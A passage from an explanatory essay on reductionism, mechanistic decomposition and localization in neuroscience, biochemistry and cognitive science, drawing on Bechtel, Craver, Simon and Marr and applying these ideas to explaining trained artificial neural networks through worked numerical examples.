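# Reductionism and Decomposition in Neuroscience and Cognitive Science, and Their Use in Explaining Artificial Neural Networks

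## Parts, functions and levels: the concepts needed

Reductionism, in neuroscience and cognitive science, is the view that what a brain or mind does should be explained in terms of something more basic, such as its parts, cells or molecules. Decomposition is the research strategy that usually goes with it. A scientist divides a system into parts, works out what each part does, and then tries to show how the parts together produce what the whole does. Physiologists came to understand the heart and the cell this way, and much of neuroscience uses the same strategy. Some computer scientists now apply it to artificial neural networks, which are programs that acquire their abilities through training on data. Nobody designed the internal organization of these networks in detail, so it is an open question whether they have the kind of parts that decomposition requires.

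A person reading aloud pronounces "lead" to rhyme with "bed" in "The plumber melted the lead" and with "seed" in "The singer took the lead". A language model, which is a network trained to predict how a text continues, tends to follow the first sentence with text about pipes and the second with text about bands. We can ask how the person's brain and the network each arrive at the right meaning of the word.

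In an answer in terms of parts, one part of the reader's brain might identify the letters, and another might retrieve both words that the spelling allows. A third might keep track of the earlier words, "plumber" and "melted", and use them to favor the metal. A fourth might turn the result into movements of the tongue and lips. This division is only an illustration, but each piece of it can be tested. If a stroke destroyed only the part that uses the earlier words, the patient should read "copper" easily but have trouble with "lead". A language model doesn't need the step of identifying letters, since it usually receives text as numbered chunks that are words or pieces of words. Something in it must still carry information from "plumber" to "lead", and an investigator who thinks she has found the component responsible can switch it off and check whether the model stops mentioning pipes.

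### Phenomena, mechanisms and parts

The phenomenon is the behavior or capacity that someone wants to explain. Choosing it takes care, because even "reading a word" might mean saying it aloud, telling it apart from a nonsense string such as "leab", or grasping what it means, and a person can lose one of these abilities and keep another. Keestra (2014), in *Sculpting the space of actions*, adopts the philosopher Carl Craver's list of mistakes at this step: explaining something that does not exist, describing the phenomenon wrongly, or describing only part of it. The choice also determines what belongs in the explanation. For example, the muscles of the tongue matter to an explanation of reading aloud but not to one of silent reading.

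A mechanism is a set of parts and their operations, organized so that together they produce the phenomenon. This definition closely follows the one in *Explanation*, by the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen, who use the heart as an example. The four chambers contract and relax, the four valves stop blood from flowing backward, and the blood, also a part, only changes place. Organization covers where the parts are and when they act. The same chambers contracting in the wrong order would move little blood. A mechanism need not be a machine built for a purpose. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), Craver, Tabery and Illari give a minimal definition that requires neither a purpose nor regular operation, and they allow for mechanisms with feedback loops and parts spread throughout the system.

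Functional decomposition divides what a system does into simpler operations, while structural decomposition divides the system itself into parts. Bechtel and Abrahamsen draw their examples from cell biology, where different specialists often did the two kinds of decomposition. A biochemist can list the reactions by which a cell breaks down glucose without knowing which enzyme catalyzes each one. Microscopists saw in the early 1950s that the inner membrane of the mitochondrion, a small body inside the cell, folds inward, but nobody knew what the folds did until several years later.

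Localization assigns an operation to the part that performs it. In cellular respiration, the process by which a cell draws energy from food, each stage has a distinct location. The first happens in the fluid of the cell, the second in the interior of the mitochondrion, and the last on the folds of its inner membrane. A successful localization is also evidence that the part and the operation both exist. Microscopists had reported a structure called the Golgi apparatus in cells since the nineteenth century, but in 1949 Albert Claude and George Palade argued that it was an artifact of staining, because they could produce lookalikes from similar materials. Palade dropped this view after he showed that newly made proteins travel to that region of the cell, which packs them for export.

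Many ways of dividing a system do not produce parts in this sense. If we diced a heart into small cubes, to adapt an example of Craver's, no cube would perform an operation that helps to explain pumping. Bechtel and Abrahamsen follow Craver in calling the useful pieces "working parts". Scientists' first guesses at the working parts often fail, and Bechtel and Robert Richardson built an account of scientific discovery around this fact.

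### Three meanings of "reduction"

People who disagree about reductionism often mean different things by it. Few philosophers or biologists now dispute that an organism consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions (Brigandt and Love, *Reductionism in Biology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). This does not imply that molecules are the best thing to study, or that knowledge of molecules could replace the rest of biology. The remaining disputes are about explanation, where "reduction" has at least three meanings.

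The oldest kind of reduction is a relation between theories. On Ernest Nagel's model, which van Riel and Van Gulick set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, a theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other theory together with "bridge laws", statements that connect the two vocabularies. The gas law is a standard case. For N molecules in a volume V at pressure p, the kinetic theory of gases gives pV = (2/3)NE, where E is the average kinetic energy of a molecule. The bridge law is E = (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature and k a constant. Substituting this into the first equation gives the gas law, pV = NkT. Reducing the psychology of reading in this way would require laws of reading, laws of neurons, and a bridge law stating which neural condition is the recognition of a word, and nobody has these. Even in genetics, after decades of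 work on the question, most philosophers became skeptical that the classical theory reduces to molecular biology by derivation. One objection, which Brigandt and Love report in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that molecular biology does not consist of a small body of laws.

Explaining a whole by its parts requires no laws and can proceed one capacity at a time, even while many details are missing. Mechanistic explanations work this way, but philosophers disagree about whether to call this reduction. Craver does not. Bechtel accepts a mild form of reduction, in which a lower-level explanation adds to the higher-level one without replacing it.

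A much stronger claim is that the lowest level alone explains the whole. Craver's account of spatial memory in mice, as Keestra retells it, has four levels. A mouse learns where a platform lies hidden in a tank of cloudy water; its hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, has a special role in that learning; connections between cells in the hippocampus grow stronger with use; and molecules such as the NMDA receptor make the strengthening possible. Someone who explains wholes by parts keeps all four levels in the explanation. The philosopher John Bickle, who calls his view ruthless reductionism, holds that the cellular and molecular events explain the behavior directly and that the levels in between only help researchers find them. Bechtel's course slides, UC San Diego's *Explanation in Neuroscience 3*, contain the mechanist's reply that a mechanism works because of how its parts fit together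 and what surrounds it, and that a list of the lowest-level parts includes neither.

### Marr's three levels

"Level" also has a meaning in cognitive science that is unrelated to size. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the vision scientist Marr (1982) distinguished three questions about any device that processes information, which a cash register can illustrate.

The computational level concerns what the device computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition meets shoppers' and shopkeepers' expectations of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should make no difference, paying for them in two batches should come to the same total, and returning an item should cancel its price. The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the device does the computation. A cash register might store prices as decimal digits, add the rightmost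 column first and carry the one, or it might use binary numbers and a different routine. The level of implementation concerns the physical parts that carry out the algorithm, such as toothed wheels or transistors. Different physical systems can run the same algorithm, so a child with a pencil could add in the same way as the wheels.

Marr's three levels all describe the same machine. An algorithm is not a component of a cash register in the way that a synapse is a component of a hippocampus, and readers who confuse levels of description with levels of composition will find much of the literature on reductionism hard to follow. After David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work, neuroscientists were finding out what individual neurons in the visual system respond to. Marr thought that no number of such findings would reveal how the brain sees unless someone also worked out what the task was and what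 procedure solved it. In *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) defend the scheme from the standpoint of mechanistic explanation. They argue that the computational level brings the environment into an explanation, because the environment determines which computations a mechanism has to perform.

### Near-decomposability

Studying parts one at a time makes sense only if they behave roughly the same on their own as they do in the whole system. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, a social scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gives a reason to expect this of many natural systems. He describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies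 of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is assembling.

Suppose the chance of a call while either man adds a part is 1 in 100. Tempus gets through a whole watch undisturbed with probability 0.99^1000, about 44 in a million. Hora gets through one ten-part assembly with probability 0.99^10, about nine in ten. Tempus therefore needs some 20,000 times as many attempts for each success. He also loses about 100 parts' worth of work at each interruption, while Hora loses about 5, a further factor of 20. But Hora must complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), while Tempus completes one. Simon multiplies 20,000 by 20, divides by 111, and concludes that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long. This estimate is somewhat high, because it counts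 five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts when a successful one takes ten. An exact count gives about 2,000. Simon did not want anyone to take the figure seriously for biology. His point was that evolution produces complex things far faster where stable intermediate forms exist, so most of the complex things in nature should turn out to be assemblies of assemblies.

Such systems tend to show what Simon calls near-decomposability, meaning that interactions are strong within the parts and weak between them. He pictures a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room settles to a single temperature after a few hours, while the rooms still differ from one another. After some days the whole building is at one temperature.

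A case with four temperatures shows why this matters for research. Let A1 and A2 be the cubicles of one room and B1 and B2 those of another. Heat flows between cubicles of the same room at a rate of 1 per degree of difference, and between any two cubicles in different rooms at a rate of 0.01. The temperature of A1 then changes at the rate

(A2 − A1) + 0.01(B1 − A1) + 0.01(B2 − A1),

and the other three follow the same pattern. From a start of 40, 20, 20 and 0 degrees, the equations give these values:

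| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 30.9 | 28.3 | 11.7 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 29.4 | 29.1 | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| 100 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 19.8 | 19.8 |

If we treat room A as sealed, we predict 31.4 and 28.6 degrees at time 1. Both predictions are within half a degree of the truth, so in the short run each pair can be studied alone. Over longer times the other room matters, but only through its average temperature. When we add the equations for A1 and A2, the flow between them cancels, and the average of room A changes at the rate 0.02 × (average of B − average of A). If B1 and B2 had both started at 10 degrees instead of 20 and 0, the average of room A would have followed exactly the same course.

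All of this depends on the gap between the two rates. Differences within a room die away at a rate of 2.02, and the difference between the rooms at 0.04, about fifty times more slowly. If the coupling between rooms is raised from 0.01 to 1, both rates become 4. Differences within a room then no longer settle before the difference between rooms, so an investigator has no more reason to group A1 with A2 than with B1.

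Simon admits that "vanishingly few" of all conceivable systems would be nearly decomposable, but he thinks real systems have this property far more often than chance would suggest, for the reason his watchmaker parable illustrates. He also worries that his evidence may be skewed, since many systems without the property might exist but go largely unnoticed because people cannot understand them. He notes that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances. Neighboring brain regions may therefore interact little, and strongly coupled parts need not be next to each other.

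### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made up of many small ones. Its basic part is the unit, which multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. For example, if a unit has inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −0.2, no added constant, and a function that replaces negative sums with zero, its activation is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the second weight were −1 instead, the sum would be −2 and the activation would be 0. Engineers arrange units in layers, where the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next.

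Most large language models are transformers, which add a second kind of component, the attention head. A transformer keeps a list of activations for each chunk of the text, and each layer updates all the lists. Attention heads move information between the lists. At the position of "lead", a head computes a score for that position and each earlier one, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, mixes information from the positions in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the list for "lead". If "melted" and "plumber" get large shares, what the network has computed about them becomes available at "lead". The model uses the final layer's output to compute a probability for every chunk of text that might come next.

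The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them, usually by gradient descent. A program runs the network on an example, measures the error of its output, calculates how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose a network has a single weight w, its output is w × 2, and the correct answer is 6. If w is 2, the output is 4 and the squared error is 4. At that point the error changes by −8 per unit of w, so with a step size of 0.05 the weight rises by 0.4 to 2.4. The output becomes 4.8 and the squared error falls to 1.44. Training a large language model repeats this process over an enormous quantity of text, adjusting billions of weights at once.

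Engineers thus choose the number of layers, heads and units, but they write no rule about plumbers. The blueprint gives a structural decomposition of the network, but investigators have to find out whether a head or a unit is a working part or just an arbitrary piece, like one of Craver's cubes. Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by their internal parts and operations, look instead for patterns spread across many units. The watchmakers' argument does not apply directly to networks. Engineers can save the weights, stop training for a week and resume without loss, so interruptions do not disadvantage a network that lacks stable subassemblies. If training does produce weakly coupled parts, it must do so for some other reason.

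Researchers can observe and control an artificial network in ways that no neuroscientist can observe and control a brain. They can read every weight and activation, while even the best electrodes record from only a tiny fraction of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain. They can also repeat a run exactly, because a network with fixed weights starts each run from the same state, whereas a person who rereads the plumber sentence does so with changed memory and expectations. (Exact repetition takes some care in practice, because parallel hardware may add numbers in a varying order and round them differently.) Researchers can also change any component, for instance by setting one head's output to zero or replacing it with the output from the run on the singer sentence, and then restore it, whereas a surgical lesion is permanent and rarely confined to a single region.

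The lowest-level description of a network is complete from the start. Anyone with the weights can write out every multiplication that leads from "The plumber melted the lead" to the next word, and so predict the output perfectly. In Marr's terms, we know the implementation but not the algorithm. Simon thought a person could be a reductionist in principle and still a holist in practice, because working out what a complex whole will do from its parts and their laws is not trivial. Large networks are a very clear example. This kind of analysis requires the weights, which some companies publish. When a company keeps them private, outside researchers can mostly only send in text and study the output.

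## Decomposition and localization as a fallible research strategy

In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) use historical cases from cell biology, genetics and brain research to explain how scientists find a mechanism when they know neither its parts nor what the parts do. In their account, scientists begin by assuming that a system divides into a few parts with one job each, and they learn how the system is really organized from the ways this assumption fails. Bechtel and Richardson treat decomposition and localization as heuristics, which make a search manageable but sometimes lead to a wrong answer.

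Their opening chapter, *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, compares research with chess. A game of 60 moves with about 30 legal choices at each move has 30^60, or roughly 10^88, possible courses, so players examine only a few of them. Scientists face a similar combinatorial explosion when parts interact. Suppose we want to predict a population's genetic makeup from that of the previous generation, and each of *n* genes has *a* variants. If organisms inherit the genes independently, we need only the frequency of each variant, which takes *n*(*a* − 1) numbers. If some variants tend to be inherited together, we need the frequency of every combination, which takes *a*^*n* − 1 numbers. For six genes with ten variants each, the count rises from 54 to 999,999.

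Assuming that genes are independent gives a geneticist a problem she can solve, but her answers will be wrong wherever the genes are linked. Bechtel and Richardson stress that heuristics fail systematically. The errors occur exactly where the simplifying assumption is false, so they show which interactions the scientist left out.

Simon's watchmaker argument does not guarantee that the assumption usually holds. Bechtel and Richardson accept that complex things may arise more easily from stable parts, but they follow the biologist Richard Levins and the philosopher William Wimsatt in doubting that the parts stay independent. Once joined, parts can specialize and come to rely on one another. Mitochondria, for example, descend from free-living organisms, but nobody can now understand how they work without considering the cell around them. Scientists find out how far a given system divides by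 trying to divide it.

### From one speech center to interacting regions

Before researchers can look for a system's parts, they have to decide which system produces the phenomenon. Bechtel and Richardson call this identifying the locus of control. In the eighteenth century, Lavoisier showed that breathing involves a slow kind of burning, which he thought might happen in the lungs. Physiologists did not settle on the cells of the body's tissues until the 1870s. Researchers also disagreed about where to locate the mind. Around 1800, some anatomists still placed the passions in the organs of the chest and abdomen, while the physician Franz Josef Gall assigned all mental faculties to the brain.

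Gall then took the simplest next step, direct localization, which assigns a whole capacity to a single part. He remembered schoolmates who were good at memorizing words and had protruding eyes. According to *Franz Josef Gall*, he concluded that an enlarged organ of verbal memory behind the eyes was pushing them forward. He went on to look for other faculties in other places, and his followers read people's characters from the shapes of their skulls, a practice that became known as phrenology.

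The French physiologist Pierre Flourens tested the idea by removing parts of animals' brains. He removed one pigeon's entire cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and kept the bird alive by force-feeding it. According to *Pierre Flourens and the Discrediting of Phrenology*, it did not respond to sights or sounds and moved only when prodded. Flourens assigned the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, its own function, but he found no divisions within the cortex. In an 1824 passage translated in *Theories of brain localization from Flourens to Lashley*, he called unity "the great reigning principle" of the nervous system. He later dedicated *Phrenology Examined*, a book against Gall, to the memory of Descartes.

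Flourens had a much better method, but he was wrong that the cortex acts as a unit. The birds he studied have little cortex, and his large cuts could have hidden small divisions within it. Bechtel and Richardson discuss him in a chapter on the rejection of mechanism. A physiologist who believes the cortex acts as a unit can describe what it does, but has no obvious way to investigate how it does it.

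Gall's idea about speech survived the collapse of phrenology. One of his patients, a soldier with a sword wound behind the left eye, could no longer name people he knew well and called them "Mr. Such-a-one". Gall's former student Jean Baptiste Bouillaud kept the hypothesis alive, as *Localization Theory Revived* relates. In 1861 Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had been able to say little except the syllable "tan", found damage in the left frontal lobe, and attributed articulate speech to that region. When researchers scanned the preserved brain in 2007, they found damage deep beneath the surface that Broca could not have seen, extending well beyond what anatomists now call Broca's area.

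Even a mistaken direct localization can be useful, because other researchers can see what it leaves out. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) gives language as an example. Many researchers took Broca to have found where all of language is located. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with damage farther back, in the temporal lobe, who spoke fluently but used wrong words and understood little. He drew on a psychology that explained thought by associations, and divided language into several tasks. He proposed that the temporal region held memories of how words sound, the frontal region held memories of the movements that produce them, and nerve fibers joined the two. Bechtel and Richardson call this complex localization. Wernicke predicted from this division that damage to the connecting fibers would spare comprehension but lead to errors in speech.

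In a scheme like Wernicke's, information flows one way, from one station to the next. Closer study often reveals connections running back, through which later parts affect earlier ones. If those effects help determine what each part does, Bechtel and Richardson call the system integrated. Bechtel's main example in the brain is vision. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen listed 32 areas that process visual information in macaque monkeys and roughly 300 connections between them. That is nearly a third of the 992 one-way connections possible among 32 areas, and most of them come in pairs running in opposite directions. Recordings from single cells still show that some areas deal mainly with color and others with shape or movement. Bechtel concludes that a part can make its own contribution without working in isolation.

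For language, he points to a proposal by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Electrical stimulation near the motor cortex during surgery disrupts speech movements, while stimulation farther away disrupts grammar or meaning. Deacon suggested that widely separated areas where stimulation has the same effect exchange signals until they settle into a stable pattern, then pass the result toward the areas that control movement. The stimulation results alone don't establish this hypothesis about how the regions interact.

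### Fermentation, from one enzyme to a network of cycles

Yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. In chemical notation,

C6H12O6 → 2 C2H5OH + 2 CO2.

Nineteenth-century scientists disagreed about which system was responsible for fermentation. Louis Pasteur held that it was an activity of living yeast cells. Others looked for a chemical agent. *Building interlevel pathways* (Bechtel, 1986) explains that successes with other cell functions had encouraged them. In 1833, for instance, Payen and Persoz had extracted from malt a substance that turns starch into sugar.

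Eduard Buchner settled the dispute in 1897. He ground up yeast, pressed out the juice and added sugar, which fermented without any living cells. Critics replied that bits of living matter might remain in the juice, but Buchner and his pupils answered them. A textbook chapter of the period, *Enzymes*, attributes fermentation to zymase, "a special enzyme or mixture of enzymes". This direct localization moved the process from the cell to a substance inside it, but did not explain how a molecule with six carbon atoms becomes two molecules with two each.

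Chemists then tried to divide the reaction into steps by looking for plausible intermediate substances and testing whether yeast would ferment each one as readily as sugar. In 1911 Carl Neuberg found an enzyme in yeast that removes carbon dioxide from pyruvic acid, which has three carbon atoms, and leaves acetaldehyde, which has two. Two years later he proposed a sequence of operations in which each used the product of the one before. In his scheme, sugar breaks down into a three-carbon compound called methylglyoxal, some of which becomes pyruvic acid. The pyruvic acid turns into acetaldehyde, and the acetaldehyde takes up hydrogen to become alcohol.

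Arthur Harden and William Young had already made two discoveries that did not fit such a line. They forced yeast juice through a filter that held back large molecules, and found that neither the residue nor the filtered liquid could ferment sugar. When they mixed the two again, fermentation resumed. The liquid still worked after boiling, which destroys enzymes, so fermentation must also need some small, heat-resistant molecule, a coenzyme. Harden and Young also found that adding phosphate made the juice ferment faster for a while, after which the phosphate turned up in a compound of sugar with two phosphate groups. This looked like a by-product, since living yeast hardly fermented it. (We now know that it barely gets into intact cells.)

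By about 1940 Gustav Embden, Otto Meyerhof and others had worked out a sequence that includes the phosphate compound as an intermediate but not methylglyoxal. Enzymes attach two phosphate groups to the sugar and then split it into two three-carbon pieces. At a later step the coenzyme NAD+ takes hydrogen from each piece and becomes NADH. A cell contains little NAD+, so this step would soon stop if nothing removed the hydrogen from NADH. The last reaction in the sequence, in which acetaldehyde takes the hydrogen and becomes alcohol, therefore keeps this much earlier step going.

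Neuberg had shown an effect of this link before anyone understood it. He added sulfite, which binds acetaldehyde and keeps it from reacting further. The yeast then made glycerol instead of alcohol, because the hydrogen that could no longer go to acetaldehyde went to a three-carbon compound from earlier in the sequence. In a simple line of reactions, a block near the end should only stop the last product from forming.

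ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work, links the steps in a similar way. When it gives up a phosphate group, it becomes ADP. The first steps of fermentation use two molecules of ATP for each molecule of sugar, and the later steps make four from ADP, a net gain of two. A cell doing little work breaks down little ATP, so ADP becomes scarce and the later steps slow down. As Bechtel and Richardson put it, coenzymes adapt the breakdown of food to the work the cell performs.

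The same accounting explains why Harden and Young's phosphate accumulated in a sugar compound. Yeast juice contains too little of the enzymes that break down ATP. When one molecule of sugar had fermented completely, the two extra phosphate groups could only be transferred to a second sugar molecule, which then fermented no further. Half the sugar therefore became alcohol, and the other half accumulated as the phosphate compound. Meyerhof showed in 1945 that adding an enzyme that splits ATP removes this block.

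Each enzyme in this integrated mechanism still has one reaction to catalyze, and biochemists can purify it and study it alone. But they can't tell from the enzyme alone how fast it will work in the cell, because that depends on reactions elsewhere. Textbook drawings tend to obscure this. Bechtel notes in *Organization and Biological Mechanisms* that biochemists usually draw fermentation as a straight pathway from glucose to alcohol, with the reactions of NAD+ at the side. Those side reactions form cycles that connect different steps of the main pathway.

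### Task analysis, knowledge of parts, and a changing question

Neuberg mostly reasoned from the overall reaction to steps that might produce it, while Harden and Young took the juice apart to see what each fraction did. Bechtel and Richardson call these the synthetic and the analytic strategy, and they think each needs the other. Justus Liebig's 1842 theory of nutrition shows how task analysis alone can go wrong. Liebig knew the chemical composition of food and waste products, and he assumed that animals only break substances down. From this he worked out a complete set of reactions that fit his data. Claude Bernard's experiments then showed that animals also build up complex substances.

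Experiments on parts can also mislead. It is hard to tell what a part contributes while the system is running smoothly, so experimenters usually have to damage or stimulate something. The psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that removing a resistor may make a radio hum, but it would be silly to conclude that the resistor is a hum suppressor. The hum shows what the rest of the radio does without the resistor. To find out what the resistor contributes, an investigator needs a hypothesis about the whole circuit. Bechtel and Richardson recommend interfering with a system in several ways, and they consider an account complete only when it explains how the parts interact in normal operation.

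The two sources of evidence can correct each other. Task analysis gives experimenters something to look for, as Wernicke's division of language did, and knowledge of the parts rules out task analyses that require operations the system could not carry out. Phosphate had no role in Neuberg's sequence, for example, and biochemists had to find a role for it because of what they learned about the enzymes.

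Findings about parts can also change the phenomenon that scientists are trying to explain. Bechtel and Richardson illustrate this with genetics in their eighth chapter. Early geneticists wanted to explain how visible traits such as eye color pass from parents to offspring. In 1941 George Beadle and Edward Tatum used X-rays to produce strains of bread mold that could no longer make a particular vitamin and grew only when it was supplied. Each defect was inherited as if it involved a single gene. Beadle and Tatum concluded that genes control individual chemical reactions, apparently through enzymes. Geneticists then turned to explaining how genes relate to enzymes, and eye color became a remote consequence of that relation. Research on fermentation changed in a similar way. Biochemists found that muscle breaks down sugar by nearly the same steps as yeast but produces lactic acid instead of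 alcohol. They then needed to explain how cells obtain energy without oxygen. In that process, alcohol is a waste product for the yeast.

A functional division can also fit much of the evidence and still be wrong. Bechtel has argued that this happened in research on memory. Many psychologists divided memory into systems, such as episodic memory for events in one's own past, semantic memory for general knowledge, and procedural memory for skills. They could cite Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus on both sides in an operation in 1953. He could no longer remember new events, but he got better from day to day at tracing a star seen only in a mirror, without recalling that he had practiced. Other psychologists thought that the important divisions were between processes, such as encoding and retrieval, or the analysis of a word's appearance and of its meaning, and that different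 kinds of remembering use overlapping sets of these processes.

The two views predict different results for an experiment that Teresa Blaxton published in 1989. Her participants either read a word or produced it from a clue about its meaning, and later took several memory tests. Free recall and recall cued by similar-looking words both concern a past event, so both should use episodic memory. But people did better at free recall after producing the words, and better with the look-alike cues after reading them. They also did better on general-knowledge questions after producing the words, although those questions should use semantic memory. The results depended on whether a test called for a word's meaning or its appearance, not on which of the two supposed systems it belonged to.

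Bechtel sides with the process view because only processes provide the decomposition that an explanation of memory needs. Attributing semantic memory to a semantic memory system merely restates the phenomenon. Bechtel and Richardson had warned that a decomposition gains nothing if its component operations are as complex as the original capacity. The process view also has a problem. People with amnesia can fail to recall words but still show normal effects of recent exposure to them, even on some tests that depend on meaning, and a simple contrast between appearance and meaning doesn't predict this. Dividing memory into processes also didn't settle where those processes take place. Bechtel described rival hypotheses about the hippocampus and rival attempts to match areas of the frontal cortex with memory processes.

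### Networks whose units have no subtask

Both sides of the memory dispute expected to find parts with intelligible functions, but the ninth chapter of Bechtel and Richardson's book takes up systems that may have no such parts. The chapter begins with the nineteenth-century neurologist John Hughlings Jackson, who thought the nervous system represents the body's movements several times over, at higher and lower levels of control. It ends with networks of genes that regulate one another. In between, it discusses parallel distributed processing, an approach many cognitive scientists took up in the 1980s, in which many simple units influence one another through weighted connections. One of the best-known examples is David Rumelhart and James McClelland's 1986 model of English verbs, which used the same connections to produce "walked" from "walk" and "went" from "go", with no separate part for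 rules and no list of exceptions.

A very small network shows the difficulty. It has four input units and two output units, and has to learn two pairs:

- Pair A: the input (1, 1, −1, −1) should give the output (1, −1).
- Pair B: the input (1, −1, 1, −1) should give the output (1, 1).

A simple learning rule sets each weight by multiplying the input by the output for each pair, adding the two products and dividing by 4. The weights are then:

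| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Output 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For the first input pattern, output 1 is 0.5 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 1, and output 2 is −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = −1, as pair A requires. Pair B works too. But no connection belongs to either pair. If we cut the connection from input 1 to output 1, output 1 falls from 1 to 0.5 for both patterns. We can say that each unit adds up weighted inputs, but that is not a step such as "look up pair A".

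Bechtel and Richardson held that functional decomposition fails for systems of this kind because an investigator cannot divide the task into subtasks that make sense as steps toward the result. Localization fails too, since there are no such subtasks to assign to units. Structural decomposition is still possible because the network consists of units and connections that follow known rules. They thought mechanistic explanation was also still possible, and titled the chapter's conclusion "Mechanistic Explanations without Functional Decomposition and Localization". Such an explanation shows how the behavior arises from interactions between simple components, and it relies almost entirely on how those components are connected.

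This conclusion depends on what we count as a part. The small network can also be described exactly as measuring how closely an input matches each of the two patterns, then adding the two stored outputs in those proportions. In this description, pair A has its own component, which is a pattern across all four inputs and isn't contained in any single unit or connection. Someone who knows how the weights were set can easily find this description, but in a large trained network nobody knows in advance which patterns to look for, or whether they exist.

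Training can also produce a division of labor among larger components. Bechtel cites a 1991 experiment by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto, who combined three networks with a fourth that selected which of them should respond to each input. The system had to either identify a letter or report its location. In a simple version, a network with no intermediate layer came to handle location, and one with such a layer came to handle identification. The experimenters did not assign these tasks, but they did supply the separate networks and the means of choosing between them, so the result doesn't show that a uniform network would divide itself in the same way.

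Some philosophers think the ninth chapter concedes too much to count as a defense of mechanism. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that decomposition and localization define mechanistic explanation, and that some explanations in neuroscience violate both. Philosophers must then either broaden the notion of mechanistic explanation to include these cases or accept them as counterexamples. Bechtel and Richardson had already broadened it. Their position is consistent, but it makes artificial networks much easier to explain mechanistically, because the complete low-level description that engineers start with is already most of a mechanistic explanation in this broad sense, before anyone has investigated how the network performs its task. People who want to know how a language model arrives at the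 right sense of "lead" are asking for the kind of functional division that the chapter gives up.

### Recomposition and a weaker kind of modularity

Even when scientists know the parts well, they still have to check that those parts would produce the phenomenon. Bechtel and Abrahamsen call this step recomposition. Harden and Young did it physically when they mixed their two fractions and fermentation resumed. For mechanisms with feedback, scientists often need a mathematical model, because people are poor at following several interacting quantities in their heads. The 2010 introduction to *Discovering Complexity* discusses the daily rhythms of organisms, for which such models have been important. In fruit flies, a protein called PER builds up over several hours and then suppresses the gene that encodes it. As the protein breaks down, the gene becomes active again.

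A diagram of this loop doesn't tell us whether the level of protein will keep rising and falling or settle down. Let d be the amount by which the level exceeds its average, and suppose that each change depends on the level one step earlier:

next d = current d − k × previous d,

where k is the strength of the suppression. If we start with 1 and 1 and set k to 0.5, the following values are 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125 and 0, and the rhythm dies out. If we set k to 1, they are 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1, and the cycle repeats forever. The parts and their connections are the same in both cases. (A real clock can't depend on hitting one exact value of k, and biologists' models include further effects that keep the rhythm steady.) Only by putting the parts together with realistic numbers can a scientist find out whether they explain a daily rhythm.

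Bechtel and Richardson say that decomposition and localization require at least what Simon called near-decomposability. White (2016) argues in *Decomposing complexity* that this is the wrong requirement for biochemical pathways, and that Bechtel and Richardson overstate the trouble that feedback causes. He thinks biochemists assume only "causal law modularity", meaning that each local reaction follows the same law in the pathway as in isolation. Suppose an enzyme in a test tube works at the rate 10 × S/(2 + S), where S is the concentration of the substance it acts on. In the cell, feedback may make S rise and fall sharply. If the formula still holds, the strategy still works, because a model can recompose the pathway by combining the formulas for all the enzymes and calculating the result. But if conditions in the cell change the 2 in the formula to a 6, the rate at S = 2 drops from 5 to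 2.5, and the test-tube measurement gives a false prediction.

White seems right about what the strategy requires. Biochemists purified the enzymes of fermentation one by one, even though cycles link the reactions. It is less certain that pathways meet even this weaker requirement, and White himself thinks they may often fail to, because local laws can be very sensitive to their surroundings. In 2000 Bas Teusink and colleagues tested this on fermentation itself. They measured most of the enzymes of the yeast pathway separately, took the remaining values from the literature, and combined them in a model. The model reached the steady state they saw in living yeast only after they added side branches, including the one that leads to glycerol. In the improved model, about half of the enzymes came within a factor of two of their rates in the living cells.

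## The case for explaining cognition directly from molecules

John Bickle, who defends "ruthless reductionism", thinks that one very successful branch of neuroscience explains memory directly from molecules. Its researchers change a molecule in an animal's neurons, observe what the animal later remembers, and conclude that they have found a molecular mechanism of memory. In his view, this is more direct than explaining fermentation by measuring every enzyme in yeast, since a biochemist would still have to combine those measurements to find out why fermentation runs as it does.

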